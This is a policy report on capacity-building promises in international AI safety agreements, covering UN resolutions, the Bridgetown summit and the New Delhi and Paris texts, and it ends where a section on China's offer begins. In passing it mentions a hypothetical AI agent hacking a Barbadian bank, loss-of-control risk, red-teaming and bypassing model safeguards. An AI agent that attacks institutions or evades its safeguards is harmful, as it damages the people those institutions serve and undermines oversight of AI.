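# AI safety toolkits, training and talent mobility in international AI commitments

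## What toolkits, training and talent mobility are meant to provide

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) usually contain principles or rules about how companies and governments should develop and use the technology. Many also offer help through shared software for testing AI systems, courses for officials and researchers, and arrangements that let specialists work in other countries. Diplomats call this capacity-building. Capacity is the lasting ability of a country's people and institutions to do a task without outside help, and here the task is AI safety. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) defines AI safety as preventing harms that range from catastrophic misuse to bias and disruption of the labour market. The offers go mainly to less-resourced countries, those short of the money, specialists,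 computing power or institutions needed to assess AI systems.

Suppose a foreign company offers a small state's health ministry a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines, free for the first year. The chatbot has good test results, but only in English. Most patients will write in a language with very little text online, and nobody in the ministry knows how to check whether the chatbot gets doses right in that language. Such a case is plausible. In Nigeria, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended more laboratory tests than made sense there.

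A safety toolkit is a reusable package of software, test data, methods or templates for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. For this ministry, it might include a few hundred patient questions in the local language with answers that local clinicians have agreed on, a program that sends the questions to the chatbot and stores the replies, and a scoring guide that separates clumsy wording from a dangerous dose. The ministry would use these to run an evaluation, which is a structured test of what the system can do, how often it fails and how harmful the failures are. A training programme teaches people to do that work, including how to decide how many bad answers are too many and how to write a finding that a procurement officer can act on. Talent mobility covers arrangements for specialists to study or work in another country, such as visas, fellowships, secondments (loans of staff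 between employers) and schemes that bring people home again. The ministry could send a pharmacist for a year to a foreign AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced AI systems, or borrow one of the institute's testers for six months.

Toolkits, training and talent mobility can each be delivered as promised and still leave the ministry no better able to test AI systems. If it gets a toolkit but no staff to use it, a busy employee will run the English questions supplied and get a reassuring score for the wrong language. If a pharmacist is trained as an evaluator but the ministry has no post for one, she will go back to dispensing and probably leave for the next foreign employer that offers her a job. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026), a brief that draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, lists this loss of skilled people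 to richer countries among the main constraints on testing. An officer who has the post but no test data or access to the model can do little except countersign the company's own results.

So the help needs a host institution that employs the trained people and maintains the tools. The World Bank similarly advises that government AI in general needs a stable budget line, a permanent internal team and a mandate that continues after the contract is signed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recommends fellowships, local think tanks and research centres at local universities in addition to ordinary courses.

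### Using AI, building AI, and testing and governing AI

"AI skills" in an international text can mean at least three things. A nurse who learns to ask a chatbot good questions is learning to use AI. An engineer who adapts a model to a local language is building it. Testing and governing AI means finding out whether a system is safe enough for a given purpose, and having the rules and authority to act on the findings.

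Only the ability to test and govern AI counts as safety capacity, though training users and developers can add a little to it. Testers need machine learning, coding and statistics, as Dias points out, so a course for engineers may teach some of the skills they need. Training nurses to recognise that a chatbot can be fluent and wrong, and to know whom to tell, is a cheap way to catch failures. But a country can train thousands of users and hundreds of developers and still have nobody who could advise the health minister to refuse an AI contract. Wider use of AI, if anything, makes this shortage worse. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* summarises a survey of 60 economies in which civil servants' access to AI tools was running ahead of formal guidance on them.

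Policy texts often merge these skills. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, contains a proposal for a single capacity-building mechanism covering talent, regulation, standards and risk governance, alongside plans to finance computing centres in developing countries. A donor could fulfil much of that programme by paying for a data centre. The scoring criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national performance, more carefully separate training that public bodies provide at home, programmes for other countries, published guidance, and tools or test datasets that others can use. But a programme for other countries needs only to include some governance, safety or ethics to qualify, so a two-week course on AI for business with one afternoon on ethics would presumably count.

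Many receiving governments want the merging, so it isn't always a ploy by donors. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a comparison of African national AI strategies, found a strong emphasis on development in every country it covered. Attention to safety was uneven and mostly focused on near-term risks. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. He also called fair access to computing power and data essential. This position is defensible, but it means that anyone judging a safety commitment has to check, line by line, which skill the money pays for.

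### What each kind of text binds anyone to do

A commitment is a statement in an international text that a state, company or body will do something, whether or not the statement is legally binding. Its legal weight depends mostly on the kind of text.

| Kind of text | Who makes it | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, which normally sign first and ratify later | States that ratify must carry it out under international law; a signature alone binds them to much less |
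| UN General Assembly resolution | UN member states, by vote or consensus | Recommends action to states; can instruct the UN's own staff, for example to set up a panel |
| Summit declaration | The governments that endorse it, sometimes with companies | Nothing in law; breaking it costs reputation |
| Company pledge | One or more companies | Nothing in international law; some national laws punish false public claims |
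| Bilateral memorandum | Two governments or two agencies | Usually nothing in law, and many say so outright; often names offices, dates and tasks |

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on the subject, but the World Bank notes that it leaves countries free to choose how they update their own frameworks. The Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed in April 2025, is a political statement, and so is the New Delhi Declaration from India's 2026 summit. Some texts fit two categories. Global Issues reported in *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that 17 states and ten AI developers had endorsed a call from a summit hosted by the French president by 20 November 2026. That call is both a declaration and a company pledge.

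A commitment's legal force is a poor guide to whether help will arrive. A treaty article that obliges its parties to "cooperate on capacity-building" requires almost nothing in practice that anyone could check. A memorandum between two health ministries that names two secondees, a start date and the office that pays their salaries may be unenforceable in court and still lead to a tester starting work within months. A treaty is, however, harder to drop when a government changes.

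### How large the gap is

The most quoted figure on the gap between high- and low-income countries comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. High-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, while only six low-income countries have one that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main global association in the field. Before the UN's summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill cited the report for a broader claim, that high-income countries have 500 teams and low-income countries only six.

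The 500 is a count of teams and the six is a count of countries, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a meaningful ratio. The six also excludes any low-income country whose working team is outside FIRST. UNIDIR's *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, treats membership of networks like FIRST as a common form of international recognition, which a working team may lack. The count is also older than the bank's August 2026 report, which took it from the World Bank's *Digital First Responders* (2024). These are cybersecurity teams, which respond to incidents such as ransomware on a tax office's computers and don't check chatbots for errors such as wrong drug doses.

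The gap is still real. Using FIRST's data for 2024, the World Bank (2025) reported that 5 of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa, and 10 of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa, had at least one operational team. These teams are the first to handle AI-assisted attacks, so the figures are a fair proxy for readiness against one kind of AI risk, but a weak proxy for the ability to test AI.

The bank's own survey of governments is a much better measure of that. Of the 24 low- and lower-middle-income countries that answered, 80 percent had no way to evaluate how their government's AI performs, or only a basic one. "Basic" covers monitoring the roll-out and counting usage, so a ministry that knows how many patients wrote to the chatbot, but not whether the replies were right, would count as having a basic system. The true share could be quite a bit higher or lower, because the sample is small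 and only 57 of the 129 economies that were sent the survey completed its core part.

*From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) draws on research that splits the capacity gap into infrastructure, technical talent, participation in global forums, and the ability of institutions to enforce international norms at home. There are rough numbers for most of these:

- **Infrastructure.** About 75 percent of the world's clusters of GPUs, the chips that train and run large models, are in the United States, according to a study that Dias cites.
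- **Public money for safety work.** Dias puts initial allocations at roughly $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. The AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada received $82 million, $65 million, $51 million and $36.5 million in 2025. India and Brazil are giants compared with the state in the example.
- **Participation.** A UN advisory body found in 2024 that seven countries, all of them rich, were party to all seven of the main AI governance initiatives outside the UN that it examined, while 118 countries were party to none.
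- **Enforcement.** The World Bank reports that 43 percent of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagree that their budget is adequate, against 15 percent in high-income countries.

Taking part in international AI safety work would not necessarily help the health ministry. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) points out that most AI safety institutes exist to watch the most advanced models for dangers such as biological and cyber misuse, loss of control and election interference. It concludes that no institution in the recent wave has a mandate to address the accountability gap that matters most in the Global South, which concerns systems already in use there. That conclusion may be too sweeping, but a secondment to an AI safety institute could well teach the pharmacist to test models for bioweapons knowledge when her minister needs to know how a system handles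 questions about paracetamol.

### Why safety agreements include capacity at all

One reason is that the risks cross borders. Companies in a couple of countries build the models, but "the risk can travel anywhere", as Gill put it in the Global Issues report. A country that can't detect a failure can't warn others about it. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that AI will make attacks like the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica more frequent and more severe. That attack, which they don't present as an AI attack, hit more than 20 government agencies and cost around 2.4 percent of a year's GDP.

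The other reason is fairness. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, says delegates to a 2025 meeting held that capacity-building is "not charity but a precondition for equitable governance". A government that can't test a system has to trust a foreign judgement of its safety and has little to contribute when other states write the standards.

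Concern that harm from AI will cross borders is a reason to fund incident response and tests for extreme dangers, which donors also want for their own protection. Local-language testing, computing power and seats on standards committees are funded more for the sake of fairness.

There is also a suspicion that talk of capacity replaces limits on developers. A training course is easier to agree to than a restriction on what a company may release, and a text made up mostly of courses can still be called a safety agreement. In November 2026, countries were pursuing the two separately. The framework under discussion in Bridgetown was one that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, and Gill said of it, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Meanwhile, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models.

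The borders argument counts against using capacity as a substitute. Training testers in a hundred countries does little to stop the release of a dangerous model in the country that built it. Competence at home also doesn't give a country leverage over a large company. Nigeria had regulators who could investigate Meta and a tribunal that backed them, but when the tribunal upheld a $220 million fine in 2025 for breaking consumer, data protection and privacy laws, Meta responded that it might leave the Nigerian market. The World Bank warns that without an agreed minimum of safeguards, developing countries may come under pressure to drop protections to attract investment.

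The best reply is that limits need people to check them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) focuses on strict limits rather than capacity building, but it still includes money for recruitment, evaluation research and trial runs of verification. Wiaterek and colleagues offer the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model because it builds safety standards into the help it gives countries with nuclear technology. That comparison supports both sides, since the agency also carries out inspections.

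Capacity also depends on obligations for developers in a more ordinary way. The health ministry's tester can't do her job unless the company lets her send the chatbot large numbers of queries, shows her its documentation and tells her when the underlying model has changed. Dias asks developers for access to models, data and documentation, which toolkits, courses and fellowships don't supply.

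## What United Nations agreements promise

Since 2024, UN member states have adopted three texts that promise help with AI: General Assembly resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building, the Global Digital Compact, and resolution 79/325, which created a scientific panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. None of the texts is a treaty, and their instructions bind UN staff but not states, so the force of each promise depends on its verb and on who has to act.

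| Text | Main verbs | Who must act | Number, deadline or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | "Encourages", "calls upon" | Member states | None for states |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | "We will", "we commit"; "request" for the Secretary-General | All member states jointly; the Secretary-General | Open software and AI models by 2030; financing options by September 2025; no sum |
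| Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | "Decides", "requests" | The UN itself | 40 experts; one report and one meeting a year; no new money |
| Geneva co-chairs' summary (2026) | "Observed" | Nobody | Next meeting on 3–4 May 2027; no sum |

China drafted resolution 78/311, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted without a vote. It encourages states to cooperate through policy exchange, technical assistance, training, joint research and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". Under that standard UN phrase, the owner of a technology can still refuse to transfer it or set a price. The resolution doesn't specify how many people should be trained or who should fund the training. A single course on building chatbots would count as acting on it, but because it only encourages cooperation, a government that offers no training doesn't breach it. The resolution's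 practical use for the health ministry with the free chatbot is that its diplomats can quote it when they ask another country for help.

The Global Digital Compact covers everything from internet access to data governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls it "the first universal agreement on AI governance" in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*. States promise to form partnerships that will develop education and training programmes and widen access to open AI models, training data and computing power. They also commit, by 2030, to develop and maintain "safe and secure" open-source software, along with open AI models and open standards. This comes closer to promising a safety toolkit than any other UN text here, but still not very close, because "safe and secure" describes the software itself. Tools for testing whether other AI systems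 are safe would be included only if a partner chose to make them.

The Compact's "we will" commits all 193 states jointly, so if the training programmes don't exist in 2030, no particular state has to explain why. The Compact's instructions to the UN are much easier to check. States asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, which led to the Global Fund he has since proposed. They also agreed to set up the panel and the Dialogue, and to review the whole Compact at a high-level meeting in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027.

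The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The resolution's main verb is "decides", and it led to the creation of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both from existing resources.

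The Panel's job is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report. It can also publish thematic briefs, which get less scientific scrutiny, as Tony Oweke explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. (Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, and so knows the process well but wasn't neutral in it.) The Panel's mandate doesn't include testing models, writing test software or training anyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers seven domains, and its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The health ministry could use such a report to check a vendor's general claims against the research, but not to evaluate the particular chatbot on offer.

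The three texts offer very little on talent mobility. They contain no visa scheme or secondments, and they don't specify a number of fellowships. A pharmacist learning to test models at a foreign institute would presumably come under "training" or "joint research", but no state has promised her a place, a work permit or a salary.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026 alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good summit, as the 2025 resolution specified. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers. GDN Online reported that the aim was to discuss how to set rules, and the meeting was not expected to produce a treaty.

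In January 2026, New York University's Center on International Cooperation proposed in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* that the Dialogue go beyond discussion and work towards a Global AI Governance Roadmap. The roadmap's first annex would be a common framework for evaluating the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, with shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and baseline transparency requirements. This would at least have given testers in small countries a framework to copy.

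The main written outcome was instead a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's page *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the "four areas of emerging convergence" they observed. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries build "capacity, not access alone". The second is that gaps in connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are "essential". The other two are human rights, especially the protection of children, and the need for governments, companies and institutions to govern AI together.

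The word "essential" is strong, but the sentence doesn't identify who would pay. The phrase about access is useful because negotiators can now cite a UN document in which two co-chairs record a broad view that access alone, such as a year's free subscription to a chatbot, isn't enough. However, the co-chairs are only summarizing what others said, and their summary doesn't bind any government.

In his opening speech, reported in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres said that more than 20 states had put forward centres to join the UN-supported Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Its members are to share knowledge and widen access to training, above all for developing countries. This promise is firmer than most in the UN texts because it involves specific centres that people can contact.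 But Guterres also said that the network would build on existing initiatives, and he gave no number of places and no travel budget. The network could end up only listing courses that would have run anyway.

Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-led the Dialogue's work on safe and trustworthy AI. Their proposals in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) include a common reference baseline for safety. The UN would assemble it from existing texts and standards, including the OECD's AI principles, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and engineers' technical standards. Each country could then decide what to build first. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want a few countries to try cross-border regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators test products together under supervision, as financial regulators already do. The ministry's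 tester would probably learn more from such a sandbox than from a lecture course, since she would work through real cases with people who had done it before.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Global Issues had reported that organisers expected about 150 participants, in person and online. According to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), more than 250 representatives of governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended. The agenda excluded military uses of AI.

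The summit's organisers planned calls to action and pledges rather than a negotiated outcome. Diplomats argue over each line of a negotiated text, and a government that accepts it has at least agreed to its wording. A summit's call to action doesn't imply such agreement, since a minister can attend without agreeing to anything. Avoiding negotiation let the summit produce a document in a day and kept any single country from blocking it.

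The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity calls on governments, companies, banks and other financial institutions, and charitable foundations to put more money into the Global South's AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Neither of the two Xinhua reports includes a sum, a date or a share for each kind of payer. A data centre would presumably count as "AI capacity". Participants also made more specific proposals, including stronger institutions to manage and respond to AI risks, and shared regional pools of the chips that run large models.

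Accounts of the summit emphasised different things. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that the Finnish transport and communications ministry took the main message to be that AI development should be human-centred and well governed, with its benefits shared more evenly. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, added that the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models. Xinhua ended its English report with investment in the Global South. Both accounts can be accurate, but without an agreed text nobody can settle which of them describes what the summit decided.

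### How the proposed framework would work

Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would have six parts, which allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists:

- safety measures that countries hold in common
- similar methods of testing
- clear standards and safeguards
- minimum requirements for transparency
- evaluation and oversight of the most advanced models by independent bodies
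- help for every country in carrying out the rest

As Gill stressed, it would be neither a treaty nor regulation, so each country could take the parts it needed for its own safety institutions. A well-known precedent with almost the same name is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. Organisations can adapt it to their own circumstances or ignore it. The UN version would presumably work similarly, with governments as the users.

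Suppose states agree on such a framework and the health ministry's government adopts it. The ministry would get a common definition of a serious incident, a common way to run and report tests, and a list of what developers should disclose. It would use the common method to test the chatbot on its own patients' questions, in its own language, and could then compare its results with those of a ministry on another continent. If the same chatbot recommended a dangerous dose elsewhere, the ministry would receive a warning written in terms it already used. 谭 reports that Guterres asked for roughly these things at the summit: comparable evaluations, uniform terminology, lessons from serious incidents, and help for each country to become better able to test whether AI systems run safely in local conditions. He also said that no single model suits every country.

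A government can adopt definitions and test methods on its own, but independent evaluation of advanced models requires access from the companies, which a voluntary framework doesn't oblige them to give. Nor does it oblige them to meet the transparency requirements. The framework therefore looks plausible as a foundation for a national testing office, but much weaker as a check on the companies whose models the office would test.

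Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further on stage. When an interviewer asked whether the developer of an AI agent that hacked a Barbadian bank should be made to pay, and whether her government needed a "kill switch" to shut out the company's models in an emergency, she said yes to both. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said, that the buyer can call a halt. According to 谭, she also argued that a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people. On testing, she asked that every country be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Guterres was the main advocate of testing in local languages, and he pointed to a new brief on capacity-building from the Scientific Panel.

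A condition of sale is a sensible tool for a small state, since it needs no international agreement. The health ministry could write one into its chatbot contract now, provided the company still wanted the contract. But a condition of sale doesn't cover the bank, because whoever sent the agent may have bought it in another country. Barbados would then not be party to the sale and would have no contract to enforce. Liability in that case would need a law, a court with jurisdiction and a company that pays, and the framework's six parts don't include it. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested by video that companies should have to accept the principles of his own call on AI security to gain access to markets. That threat would carry weight from the European Union, but Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would need other countries to join it.

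The timetable is vague too. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, quotes Guterres asking states to "develop within the next year" a framework with independent oversight. At the closing press conference, according to allAfrica, he asked them to "begin discussions" on one. States that prefer to wait can follow the second request. The reports name no body to draft the text. The obvious place to take it up is the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, but that lasts two days. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and states had not chosen his successor when the summit met.

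### Who is in the room, and what they can do there

The UN's strongest claim to lead this work is that every country is a member. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can hardly be literally true, because the UN counts 163 delegations in Geneva, which would leave only 52 with earlier experience, and 49 African countries alone had endorsed a continental declaration on AI the year before. He may have meant the main initiatives outside the UN, which would fit his own advisory body's 2024 finding that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

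Egriselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, said in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that many states were eager "to finally have a say". The choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs was an attempt to move attention away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the smallest states in the UN, will co-chair the 2027 session with the ambassador of South Korea. A co-chair from such a small state has good reason to keep local testing on the agenda.

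Still, universal membership makes agreements less precise. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the Panel and so adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The same pressure probably explains why texts that everybody accepts tend to encourage training rather than require it. Participation also costs money, and Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a dedicated trust fund to pay for poorer participants, like the one for the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC.

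The most serious doubts about the UN concern money. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. UN bodies compete for the funds that do exist. Oweke describes agencies that fight over mandates as donor contributions shrink, lobby governments to favour them in negotiations, and give self-serving advice about the rules. A less-resourced country that asks the UN for help should therefore find out whether the agency advising it also hopes to run the programme.

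The UN's record on speed is more mixed than its reputation suggests. States agreed to create the Panel in September 2024, and it first met about 18 months later, in March 2026. It then published its preliminary report in four months, while the IPCC takes six or seven years over an assessment and the equivalent body for biodiversity takes about three. The politics took far longer than the science, and the framework that Guterres wants within a year is almost entirely political. The US and China, where the strongest models come from, are still competing for the lead, and the Al Jazeera report describes international regulation as distant. A fast report also gets less review, which matters if a ministry relies on it.

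In Oweke's account of the fight over the Panel's independence, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the Panel, with some administrative guidance and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence it. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 experts hold their main job at large US technology firms. That may be defensible, since much of the relevant research happens inside companies and the Panel should include someone familiar with it. But the resolution didn't specify how the Panel's rules of procedure would be decided, whereas in the climate and biodiversity bodies a plenary of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

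The Panel's distance from governments also means that they can ignore its findings. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora say that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate over them work separately, with no structured way to talk to each other. They want a formal channel from the Panel into the Dialogue's negotiations before the May 2027 session.

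## What summit declarations, regional bodies and national offers promise

Outside the UN, most promises of help with AI come from a series of summits that individual governments have hosted since 2023, or from countries acting on their own. Summit declarations are easier to agree on than UN texts because a government that dislikes the wording can decline to sign.

### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was mainly about the dangers of the most advanced models. Its outcome was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published and 28 countries and the European Union endorsed. In its one clause on help for poorer countries, the signatories "welcome" policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", which does not commit them to adopt or fund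 any. The signatories' agenda also includes "tools for safety testing" and public sector capability, but as part of the policies that each country would build for itself. Britain separately announced funding for AI for Development, an £80 million programme that it set up with Canada and other funders and that began in Africa.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced a more useful text, the Ministerial Statement, though people usually cite the shorter Seoul Declaration. Ten countries and the EU signed the Declaration. The EU and 27 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Statement a day later, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The ministers wrote that "we plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets, as appropriate", through their AI safety institutes.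 They also recognised that test methods must account for different languages and cultures. The health ministry with the free chatbot lacks evaluation datasets, which are test questions with agreed answers. But "plan" is weaker than "will", and "as appropriate" leaves each institute to decide what it shares.

A second clause on capacity in the Ministerial Statement recognises a need for joint research and talent development with developing countries, to improve "their capabilities in AI design, development and utilization". That list omits testing, so even at a summit on AI safety, the skills ministers had in mind for poorer countries were building and using AI. A third Seoul text mentions the joint creation of evaluations and a network "among key partners", but only the ten countries, all of them rich, and the EU agreed to it.

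The Paris summit of February 2025 moved further from safety. Its statement focused on sustainability, human rights and inclusion, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. They list 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as endorsers. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Britain said the text was unclear on global governance and didn't go far enough on national security. The statement also announced a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support capacity-building projects in several fields, including audit, which is a form of testing.

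### The New Delhi Declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The resulting declaration has seven themes, and each comes with at least one ready-made resource. The text on Vikaspedia, an Indian online encyclopedia that reproduces the government's release, introduces them with these verbs:

- the Trusted AI Commons, which pools tools, benchmarks (standard tests) and good practice: "recognize the development of"
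- principles for reskilling workers and a playbook on AI workforce development: "take note of"
- the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on wider access to basic AI resources: "take note of"
- the Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that have worked: "take note of"
- a network of institutions that use AI in science: "take note of"
- a platform for exchanging experience of AI and social empowerment: "take note of the development of"
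- principles for efficient AI systems, and a playbook on AI infrastructure: "recognize" for the principles and "take note of" for the playbook

The UN General Assembly agreed in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and governments presumably read the phrase the same way in a summit text. A government could therefore endorse the New Delhi Declaration and ignore everything on the list. Many appear to have done so, since 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter, little more than a quarter of the number that endorsed the Declaration.

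The text describes nearly every item as voluntary, and some as non-binding too. The nearest thing to a commitment comes at the end, where the endorsers "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". Training for public officials, which the health ministry would probably want most, appears only once, in a list of what the world needs to realise "the full promise of AI", and the text doesn't require anyone to provide it.

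A free collection of tests is useful even if governments only noted it, but the weak wording matters later, when someone has to keep the collection up to date. Singh and colleagues raise this problem about the Global AI Impact Commons, on which Carnegie India itself worked as an adviser. They warn that without continuous checking, a permanent institution and stable funding, it could become "an unreliable archive". They would also like it to include AI projects that failed. A ministry deciding whether to accept a free chatbot could learn more from those than from success stories, which the vendor will readily supply.

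Counts of the endorsers differ because the list grew and because some writers count international organisations separately. On 21 February 2026, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from News On AIR, India's public radio service, reported 88 countries and organisations. *India AI Impact Summit* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) broke that down into 86 countries and two organisations. *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) put the figure at 91 by 6 March. The latest dated count, from Carnegie India on 30 April, is 92 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

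Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed two voluntary commitments in New Delhi, separate from the Declaration. In the first, they agreed to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems. The second, which is the most relevant New Delhi promise for the health ministry, concerns tests in languages and cultures that existing tests cover badly. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes it as promising collaboration with governments on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for such languages, which is close to what the ministry needs. However, the commitment leaves companies flexible about tools and test methods. A company that improved its testing in Hindi and Swahili could reasonably say that it had kept its word, so better tests for a language with a few hundred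 thousand speakers may take a long time to arrive.

### The Paris Call

Leaders and companies agreed on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is about frontier models, at a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Few of the states that signed it have companies that build such models, which raises the question of what the other states gain.

The main promise is a "publicly accessible shared repository", which signatories agree to create in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. It "could" include benchmarking tools, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and they recognise that the existing international network of AI safety institutes can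 help make test methods "accessible to countries across different regions".

A public repository would let the ministry's tester read the results without belonging to any group. She would find out, for instance, how easily people can bypass the safeguards of the model underneath the chatbot. She probably wouldn't find anything on medicine doses, because the text's priorities are cyber attacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The text doesn't name a host or an opening date for the repository.

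Two other passages could help countries that only buy AI. In one, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, so the ministry could request that information specifically. In the other, policymakers "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Prime Minister Mottley's example of a hacked Barbadian bank might be such a case, though one bank may not count as large-scale. The call also favours rapid alerts about serious incidents, but the signatories promise only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism "would help". The call offers no training or staff exchanges.

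The number of signatories varies by date. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states on 9 November (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with ten companies and four civil society organisations. A day later, the Dutch government listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, because the Japanese developer Sakana AI was missing. By 20 November, 17 states and ten developers had signed. The Dutch and French versions also include "verification" among the urgent priorities, which the Canadian version omits.

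As one of the world's poorest countries, Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call, could press for a repository that covers more than bioweapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta hadn't signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power.

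The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, which the Paris Call cites, is stronger on capacity. The President of Finland's office published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, signed by leaders from 20 states, including Kenya and South Africa, and by the European Commission's president. It asks governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries in all regions "have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". "Ensure" is much stronger wording than "take note", but "access" to a trusted evaluation may just mean receiving a report that someone else wrote.

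### China's offer

China has made the only large offer that specifies a number and an end date. China made it in two parts, on consecutive days in July 2026.

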